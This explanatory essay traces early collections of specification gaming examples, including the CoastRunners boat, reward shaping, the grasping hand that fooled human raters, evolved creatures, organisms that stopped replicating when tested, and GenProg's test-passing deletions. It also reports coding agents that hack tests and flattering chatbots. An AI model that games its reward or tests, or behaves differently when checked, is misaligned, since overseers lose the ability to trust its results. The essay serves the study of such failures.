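# Early Collections of Specification Gaming Examples in AI

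## What specification gaming is and where the first lists came from

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without doing what the person who set it wanted. For example, a student who earns marks for correct homework answers can copy them from a classmate without learning the material. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the same problem in artificial intelligence, where a system that learns by pursuing a score finds a way to raise it that its designer didn't intend. Much recent work calls this reward hacking.

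The best-known collection of such cases is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, opened in April 2018. In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), she called it a master list because she had assembled it from other people's existing lists.

### How a score steers a search

Most of the early examples come from two families of methods. One is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world, and the reward function is the rule that determines its reward. At first the agent acts more or less at random. When an action happens to bring reward, training adjusts the agent to repeat it more often in similar situations. After enough rounds, the agent mostly acts in ways that have earned reward.

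An evolutionary algorithm starts instead with a population of candidate solutions, such as circuit layouts or the bodies of simulated creatures. It scores each one with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with small random changes, drops the low scorers, and repeats this over many generations. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming. Both procedures get information about the designer's purpose only through a numerical score.

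In a 2017 Lego-stacking experiment, Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to turn the red block over, which also lifted that face off the table and was much easier than stacking. Fitness functions fail in the same way. In 2015 Jesús Higueras scored simulated creatures by their average height during a run, hoping to breed one that would cling to the ceiling. The winning creature used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds.

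Designers sometimes create a loophole while trying to make a task easier to learn. An agent that gets reward only for finishing a long task may never finish it by chance, and so never learn anything. Reward shaping addresses this by adding intermediate rewards. Krakovna and colleagues explain that these extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based", a condition Andrew Ng and colleagues set out in 1999. The designer assigns every state *s* a value Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), leaving aside the discount on later rewards. The shaping rewards around any closed loop then add up to zero. The shaping rewards in OpenAI's boat race lacked this property, so the boat could keep earning them by driving in circles.

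A better learning algorithm does not prevent specification gaming and may make it worse. A weak algorithm may never find the intricate solution that a slightly wrong reward permits, and then the mistake in the reward stays hidden. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a clever exploit is even a good sign for someone who only wants to test the algorithm, since the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

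The vocabulary causes some confusion. A reader who commented on Krakovna's original post (preserved in a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*) objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. The objection is fair for the early examples, since nothing in the Lego agent's training gave it any notion of stacking. It is less clearly right about current systems. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that reason explicitly in writing about how to fool the grader.

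### Badly designed and badly implemented rewards

In a later review of her list, Krakovna sorted the examples by the source of the mistake. She used "reward gaming" for cases in which the designer chose the wrong reward function. The boat race belongs here because the score was a poor measure of winning. She used "reward tampering" for cases in which the reward function was implemented incorrectly, or was part of the environment and could be affected by the agent's actions. Her example was an agent that triggered a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert and collected a huge number of points.

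Two less famous entries show the same contrast. A simulated pancake-making robot from 2018 earned reward for the time its pancake spent off the ground, and learned to throw the pancake as high as it could. The simulator worked correctly, so only a different reward would help. In a 2021 experiment with a simulated running animal, the Half Cheetah, the reward was forward velocity, which is a reasonable goal for a runner. The agent reached enormous speeds by spinning until it caused an overflow error, which happens when a number grows too large for the computer to store correctly. To prevent this, the simulator has to be fixed.

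By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had shifted the boundary slightly. They treated simulator bugs as a separate class and used "reward tampering" more narrowly, for an agent that interferes with the physical form of the objective, whether in a computer's memory or in a person's head. They also argued against dismissing simulator bugs as a curiosity of simulators, because the agent exploits a false assumption that the designer may never have noticed making. A system that manages real traffic could likewise rest on the false assumption that the routing software has no security holes.

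Krakovna wrote in her review that the list had no real case of an agent taking control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because agents at the time could take too few actions. The closest example on the list may be Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that searched for useful new concepts and gave each a "worth". It found the concepts with the highest worth and listed itself as their author. Rogero has since reported closer cases, in which coding agents hack the automated tests meant to check their work.

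### The lists before the master list

The collections appeared over less than three years, most of them in a few weeks of early 2018.

- **July 2015:** Stuart Armstrong posted *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, a short list that opens with a program that pauses Tetris so as never to lose.
- **21 December 2016:** OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* described the boat race.
- **11 February 2018:** AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) offered a brief list that its compilers called "highly incomplete".
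- **14 February 2018:** Alex Irpan published an essay on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, with several examples in it.
- **March 2018:** Joel Lehman and colleagues released a collection of anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computing.
- **By April 2018:** Gwern Branwen had added a list of alternative examples to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a page about a much-repeated story that probably never happened.
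- **2 April 2018:** Krakovna announced the master list.

Catherine Olsson, a researcher at Google whom Krakovna also thanked, kept what Simonite (2018), reporting for *Wired*, called a "private zoo of AI bugs".

The lists had different criteria. AI Impacts accepted any unexpected kind of solution, whether it came from a misspecified goal or from successful optimisation. Krakovna was stricter: she admitted that specification gaming is "a somewhat vague category", but included only behaviours that are clearly hacks and left out solutions that are merely poor or surprising. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate an undesirable trick from a welcome invention such as Move 37, which astonished Go experts when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Some entries are borderline. In one, an agent made a key reappear in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the entry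 includes a note that this may be an intended feature of the game.

### Growth, credit and upkeep

The list opened with 30 examples. By the time of Krakovna's review, readers had contributed 20 more through an online form, and in April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

Krakovna credited the hard work of finding and summarising the examples to the compilers she drew on ("Gwern, Lehman, Olsson, Irpan, and others") and to the people who sent in new cases. She wrote that she had spent about ten hours in all deciding what qualified, putting the entries into a common format and tidying some of the summaries.

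The spreadsheet had a column for credit, so readers can check how many entries came from each source. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy that a third party stored in April 2024, has 62 entries, the newest about work from 2021. The table counts the entries that credit each earlier compiler, and an entry with shared credit counts once for each compiler credited.

| Compiler | Entries | Of which shared with someone else |
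|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | 12 | 6 |
| Gwern Branwen | 10 | 2 |
| Alex Irpan | 2 | 0 |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2 | 1 |
| Catherine Olsson | 2 | 2 |

Twenty-six entries, about two fifths of the list, credit at least one of these compilers, and two of those entries credit two. Another 28 credit somebody else, often a person who sent in a single case, though Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2020 article, supplied five. Eight entries, including the boat race, have no credit.

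These figures are a rough guide to who found what. Two of the eight blank entries give Lehman and colleagues as their original source, so that collection's real share is nearer 14. The figures understate Armstrong's contribution the most. His 2015 list begins with the Tetris program, a simulated bicycle and a soccer robot, but the spreadsheet credits no one for the first and Branwen for the other two. At least four of the ten entries under Branwen's name describe work from 2019, so he kept contributing after the launch.

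A later, undated copy has 69 entries and is confusingly headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the name of a related kind of failure. It drops the credit column and lists the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal for each case. Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew, who had also contributed an example, for help with these more structured descriptions. Most of the nine additions involve language models, including a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a user. At least one entry now has the wrong description. It was about creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves, but it now describes a different simulation, in which creatures ate their young.

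Entries have also disappeared from the list. In November 2018, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* described two that are missing from the 69-entry copy. One model judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, and a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms relied on the two kinds arriving in alternating order. Both are examples of dataset bias, a regularity in how data were collected that lets a model succeed without learning the intended task. Krakovna may have decided that this was a separate problem, which would fit her narrow definition, but the copies don't include reasons for the deletions. A third deleted entry, about a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back, had only a tweet as its source.

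Krakovna's post still linked to both the spreadsheet and the submission form in March 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, the list has "hundreds of examples", but both copies have far fewer. The newest case in the longer copy dates from 2023, but forum posts still linked to *Specification gaming examples in AI* as late as July 2026.

### Why collect them at all

Krakovna argued for a long list because of how people respond to a single example. They usually suggest a way to close that particular loophole, she wrote, and the fix tends to look obvious in hindsight. After fifty examples, they can more easily see that closing loopholes one at a time will not scale.

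The Lego task supports her point. Krakovna and colleagues explain that to block the flipping trick, the designer would have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and also that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is easy to state once someone has seen the agent flip the block, but thinking of them all beforehand is harder, even in a task with only two blocks.

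The list's fifty or sixty entries are not all independent surprises, which limits how much the count can show. In the 62-entry copy, seven titles begin with "Evolved creatures", six entries come from work on learning rewards from human feedback, and three describe PlayFun, a program for playing Nintendo games. Several of the creatures exploit much the same weakness, a physics simulation in which they can gain energy or speed for free, so properly fixing that simulator would close a handful of loopholes at once. Many unrelated mistakes still remain after any sensible grouping, and Krakovna's argument requires only that there be too many to foresee.

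## The CoastRunners boat race, OpenAI 2016

The boat race example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI blog post that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published on 21 December 2016. OpenAI had recently begun using Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents, and CoastRunners was one of the games it tried. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

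Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games. Instead of racing, the trained agent turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

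Clark and Amodei also make the stronger claim that the loop scored more than a boat could by completing the course normally. Agents often settle into a mediocre strategy because they never try anything better, and more training can sometimes fix that. If the claim is right, more training would not have sent this boat back to the course.

The post does not explain how OpenAI worked out the best possible score for a normal race. It also leaves out the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, the training time and any description of the human players. The 20 percent figure is hard to interpret without that description, since people trying to win the race would have passed up points. The post included a screen recording of the looping, so that behavior is not in doubt.

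Six months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had described this kind of failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They called it reward hacking and illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it earns reward for not seeing any mess. They listed six sources of the problem, and the boat fits the one they called Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally goes along with success stops doing so when a system optimises it strongly. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses might be a decent measure of how much it cleans, until the designer rewards bleach use and the robot pours the bottle down the drain. They knew of a few real cases, but they thought the work so far was mostly theoretical and asked for experiments that could induce the problem, as the boat race later did by accident.

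### Why the loop paid better

An example with invented numbers shows how circling a few targets can outscore finishing the course. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 time steps and the full course has 100 targets worth one point each. A boat that drives the whole course gets 100 points. A boat that stays in the lagoon and hits three targets on each 25-step circle completes 40 circles and gets 120 points.

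The result depends on how long the three targets take to reappear, which the game's designers probably never considered in terms of which strategy would score higher. If the delay were 30 steps, the two strategies would tie, and with any longer delay racing would win.

In a run of 1,000 steps, any finishing bonus above 20 points would make racing the better plan. But if the run can last 2,000 steps and ends when the boat crosses the line, no fixed bonus makes it better to race straight away. Ignoring the trip between lagoon and course, the boat can circle for 1,000 steps and then complete the race, which gives it 220 points plus the bonus. Racing straight away gives it 100 points plus the same bonus. The bonus would have to shrink by more than 0.12 points for every step of delay, because the boat scores 0.12 points per step in the lagoon.

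### The bicycle, the soccer robot and reward shaping

Researchers had seen such loops before. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it could keep earning reward by riding in circles. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

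Stuart Armstrong's 2015 list includes this alongside the case of a soccer robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible.

In both cases the designers had added a reward to help the agent towards a different goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such additions are safe. Their potential-based rewards pay for the change in Φ, the value that the designer assigns to each state. With discounting included, a move from state *s* to state *s′* earns

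F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, and a loop through three states A, B and C shows why the rewards cancel:

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, however long the loop is.

With discounting, the extra rewards over *n* steps add up to γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s₀*), where *s₀* is the starting state. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the run goes on, leaving −Φ(*s₀*), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. The shaping therefore changes the value of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

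In a small example from Klassen, an agent loses one point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A careless designer then adds three points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns two points and a step back loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it moves forward and back. With no time limit, repeating this eventually earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by three with each step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra three points. A round trip then loses two points, as it did before the designer added anything.

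Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other kind of change to the reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

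### Were the boat's targets a shaping reward?

Krakovna and colleagues described the boat's targets as another badly designed shaping reward. This doesn't quite match OpenAI's account, in which the targets were part of the game's own scoring. Nobody had added them to a separate reward for finishing, because there wasn't one.

Ng and colleagues' theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy is best under the original reward. If that reward is the game's score, the best policy may well be to circle the lagoon, and even perfectly designed shaping would then preserve the circling. Converting the target points themselves into potential-based rewards wouldn't help either, because with discounting and no other reward, every way of driving would have the same value. The designers would first have to add a reward for finishing the race.

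Krakovna and colleagues' description is still defensible as an account of the game's design, if the designers placed the targets there to draw players along the course. But it misidentifies the researchers' mistake. Clark and Amodei assumed that a score designed by someone else measured winning, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm wrote a flawed extra reward themselves. Clark and Amodei would have had to check what the score rewarded before training on it to catch their mistake.

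### Three proposed remedies

Besides more careful reward design, Clark and Amodei suggested three lines of research, but they did not test any of them on the boat in their post. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could also evaluate the agent's runs or share control with it, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, since racing games usually reward finishing.

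They admitted that these methods could have problems of their own, but gave details only for transfer between games. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road matters little, even in a new setting where the stakes are higher. A neural network that infers the reward might also assign high values to strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal. The post doesn't mention that some behaviours are hard for people to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

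### Learning the reward from people

Christiano and colleagues, who included Amodei, developed the feedback idea. Their system shows a person two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict the answers. If R₁ and R₂ are its predicted rewards, added up over each clip, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

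exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A one-point lead therefore means a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The agent trains on the predicted reward while people keep comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray wrote that a backflip reward they had spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant result.

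In one test of a learned reward, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons between clips at the start of training instead of throughout. On the game of Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain the result. The reward model had captured only part of the goal from the early clips, and new comparisons during training were needed to correct it.

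In the other failure, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it looked as if it had taken hold. The people comparing the clips were mistaken, so the model may have predicted their judgements accurately. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem. Krakovna and colleagues cite the research paper for this example, but only the OpenAI blog post describes it. The post doesn't say how many comparisons the hand's training used.

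Later theory helps explain why learned rewards remain open to gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected total of one while lowering that of the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates its main result. When the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or is trivial. When the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, useful exceptions exist in all but some special cases. The 2026 paper extends the negative result to agents that rely on an imperfect model of their environment, and finds no matching exception for them.

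These theorems show that a harmful policy exists, but not that training will find it. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict definition that covers both learned and handwritten rewards. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its method of correcting a reward with feedback rules out hacking in this sense. The proof guarantees only that the trained policy does no worse than the base policy on the true reward, so smaller exploits are still possible.

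The grasping hand probably has a counterpart in chatbots too. The newsletter containing Clark's essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) also summarised a study by researchers at institutions including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The 11 AI models it tested affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, and participants rated flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality. A reward model that accurately predicted these ratings would score flattering answers higher.

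### Whether the agent did anything wrong

The agent played CoastRunners well by the game's own scoring. Amodei and colleagues had already made this point about reward hacks in general, writing that from the agent's point of view an exploit is "simply how the environment works". A critic could add that the example shows only that two researchers chose a bad measure.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test worlds on a grid, including one for "reward gaming", a problem for which they cited the boat post. In some of these worlds, the agent sees one reward function while the researchers grade it with another that it can't see. They conceded that this could seem unfair to the agent, but argued that the same mismatch is likely in real situations where safety matters, and that suitable algorithms could find the right behaviour even from a wrong initial reward.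 The two standard agents they tested learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure.

The critic is right that the learning algorithm worked. But OpenAI wanted a benchmark of racing, and anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. The exploit therefore made the benchmark misleading even for someone who cared only about testing algorithms. Amodei and colleagues had answered the criticism about the choice of measure before the boat example appeared. They argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that an agent can observe only in part, and that blaming each designer separately doesn't address those causes.

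### How the story changed

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes the boat race as *Incident 65*. The entry lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party. An automatic classifier labelled the failure "post-deployment", although the agent was part of an internal experiment. In a preview copy of the entry, an annotator described CoastRunners as "a plane racing game" in which the AI flew in circles around an island. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, which accompanies a textbook on value alignment, describes the behaviour correctly but calls CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's post shows a web game.

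Clark's own retelling, in an October 2025 essay first given as a talk in Berkeley, also differs from the original report. A single "high-score barrel" in the centre of the course replaces the lagoon with three targets. In 2016 the boat scored well despite catching fire, but in the essay it sets itself on fire so that it can hit the barrel again, which makes the agent sound more determined. Clark recalls that Amodei said at the time, "I love this boat", and that it explained the safety problem. He argues that there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward that correlates with being helpful. The comparison holds for the basic mistake, since both systems optimise a stand-in for what people want. But a flattering answer is harder to catch because the person judging it may like it, whereas anyone who watched the recording could see that the boat wasn't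 racing.

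## Stories from evolutionary computing and the 2018 collection by Lehman et al.

The boat race became well known because OpenAI published a post about it. Researchers in evolutionary computing had seen the same kind of failure since at least the early 1990s, but they mostly shared these stories within research groups or as comic relief during talks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collected them. It was released as a preprint in March 2018 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

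Lehman et al. explain why so few of the stories had been published. The surprise was usually a bug or a flawed measure that got in the way of the question under study, so researchers fixed it and moved on. Surprise is also subjective, which fits badly with the style of a scientific paper. Papers also conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often punish authors who include the others.

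Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the collection by sending a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. They made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, so the article has 53 authors, and most of its stories come from people who ran the experiment.

The 2018 collection is a much better source than a web list, but it has two weaknesses. Lehman and colleagues call it fact-checked without describing the checking, and some of the stories don't come from an earlier paper. In one of these, William Punch worked with physicists who supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for low-energy arrangements. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but the next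 run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The anecdotes fall roughly into four categories. Those about misspecified fitness functions are the clearest examples of specification gaming. Most of those under "unintended debugging" also qualify, if exploiting a simulator bug counts. In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. The winning programs applied forces so large that the number overflowed. The simulator then sometimes recorded a force of zero and gave the landing a perfect score.

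But in one anecdote in the debugging category, researchers had accidentally disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm. The evolved controller swung the elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. The controller did the task the researchers had set, so it's hard to call this gaming. The other two categories cover similarities to biology and valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and most of their anecdotes aren't gaming either.

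### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He scored each land creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snakelike movement, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

Taller creatures could score higher because they fell further. If a uniform tower 10 metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass starts 5 metres up and ends roughly 5 metres to one side, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores about twice as much. Falling needs no coordination, while a creature with half-evolved legs may not get anywhere.

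The remedy was to let each creature settle before rewarding motion, so that a tower would already have fallen when scoring began. Sims's 1994 paper says that on land it can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed "by simply falling over", a remark quoted on Gwern Branwen's page *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

Peter Krcah's repair was less successful. He bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

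Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A tower that stood still would now score almost nothing. In the new runs, some creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as well as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up as it fell.

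Measuring the lowest block at every moment, whichever block that was, would have ruled out both the tower and the pole, because each always has some part on or near the ground. But Lehman and colleagues warn about this kind of hindsight, and the measure would still have had problems. In Sims's jumping experiments, creatures that knocked two corners of their bodies together triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. No measure of height would have caught this, because every block really did leave the ground.

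### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria's story involves digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They can also perform computational tasks that let them run, and therefore replicate, faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to hold replication rates constant.

He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, move the mutant to an isolated test environment and measure how fast it replicated there. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

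Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards. They did not need to understand that they were being tested, because the filter deleted fast mutants that also replicated quickly during the test and left only those whose code happened to respond differently to the test inputs.

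He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept climbing. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow in the test. The test came only after a mutation, so an organism that passed could keep benefiting, as could its unmutated descendants.

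Ofria's successful fix eliminated the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. He was now measuring the organisms' behavior in the environment that mattered to him. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the master list, describes the failure of the random inputs but omits the successful fix, so readers could easily conclude that the organisms could not be stopped.

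### GenProg and the empty list

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair software, and a candidate repair's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described its failures in a 2013 keynote talk, and the 2018 collection later included several of them.

The best-known example happened when MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was sorted. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but a person writing tests for human programmers would hardly think to check that.

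In another case, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, though all of them were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, which caused the test to give full marks to every candidate in the population. The master list describes this as GenProg learning to delete the files, but in the fuller account by Lehman and colleagues, a single candidate deleted them and the others did nothing to exploit the test.

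Weimer (2013) describes several more cases in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. When the tests limited processor time to catch infinite loops, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Some of its programs sent the developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned them about spam. Given a web server with five tests and a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server, GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair. He suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass a given test.

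### How many of GenProg's repairs were real

These anecdotes don't show how often GenProg's repairs were of this kind, but a study of its published patches does. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues had reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, at a cost of $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked first whether each patch gave the right output on the tests GenProg had used, and then whether it actually removed the defect.

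| Result for GenProg | Defects |
|---|---|
| Examined | 105 |
| Reported as fixed | 55 |
| With a patch that gives correct output on the original tests | 18 |
| With a correct patch | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from tests that didn't check the program's output. Some checked only whether the program finished with an exit code of 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong. The drop from 18 to 2 came from tests that checked the output but covered too little. GenProg had produced 110 patches for those 18 defects, and 104 of them amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Some of the deletions introduced new security vulnerabilities.

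Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, since deletion is occasionally the right fix. Both results were slightly better than GenProg's.

The empty list was therefore fairly typical of GenProg's repairs. Finding it also took less ingenuity than the anecdotes suggest. Most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so a candidate either passed the last test or scored no better than the original. Without partial credit to guide it, the evolutionary search was close to random search, which tends to find deletions because they are simple.

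These results also complicate Lehman and colleagues' account of GenProg, in which better fitness functions eventually led to properly repaired programs. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected scripts and additional tests on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. Weimer's web server example shows that an extra test can lead to a good repair, but closing a loophole helps only if the search can find a real solution, and for most of these 105 defects GenProg apparently couldn't. The search space of another research project's method included correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg's included only 3 of those patches.

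Qi's group was not neutral, since one of its members, Martin Rinard, had also worked on ClearView, a rival repair system that the group reviewed favourably in the same paper. But the group had a failing test case for every patch it called incorrect and made its analysis available, so other researchers could check its judgments. It also noted that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs, which makes 105 a questionable denominator for any success rate.

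GenProg's creators look back on the project in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They accept that tests are only a partial specification, so some program can always pass them without doing what its users need, a problem they call overfitting. They see GenProg's value mainly as proof that a machine could produce useful patches for real software at all.

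They also defend some of the deletions. In one experiment, GenProg repaired a web server that was under attack, and one repair closed the security hole but disabled some single-character text replacements. When they replayed 12,000 past requests, the share whose results changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. If the hole is severe and no human operator is available, losing a rarely used feature may be a good trade. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone knowing which features users can do without, and the tests don't contain that information.

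Tests are still the standard way to judge automatic repairs, including those written by language models. The coding agents in Rogero's survey exploited the same weakness when they hacked the tests meant to check their work.

### Clever solution or exploit?

Some of the most famous stories may not be examples of specification gaming. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high tone from a low one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the working circuit, performance got worse, possibly because those parts affected the circuit electromagnetically. The circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, and Branwen adds that its performance degraded when Thompson moved it to another area of the chip.

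Lehman and colleagues classify Thompson's circuit as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. Thompson isn't one of the paper's 53 authors, so this is not one of its first-hand accounts. The master list includes the circuit as an example of gaming because it exploited peculiarities of the hardware. The disagreement is about what Thompson wanted. The circuit succeeded if he wanted to distinguish two tones on that chip in that room, but not if he wanted a design that an engineer could copy onto another chip, which the fitness function didn't require.

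In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, and got one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Branwen includes it in his list but wonders whether it is closer to dataset bias, with the laboratory as the dataset, since the circuit did perform its assigned function there. The case for gaming seems stronger here than with Thompson's circuit, which did tell the tones apart, though in an odd way, because Bird and Layzell's circuit passed on an oscillation that other machines had made.

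Researchers can sometimes determine whether a suspicious solution is an exploit by testing it on every possible case. Babak Hodjat's system evolved solutions to a signal-routing problem, but they seemed to have too few rules to work. He suspected an exploit, yet the solutions were correct in every case. They needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules. Hodjat could check every case because the problem was small, whereas GenProg's tests could cover only a few of the ways someone might use a web server.

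### Two accounts of the Q\*bert trick

Even a recent, well-documented story can change as people pass it on. In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, trying to complete each level while avoiding enemies. An evolutionary algorithm found a way to score indefinitely without finishing the first level. The agent waits for an enemy to come close, then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent collects the points and starts again.

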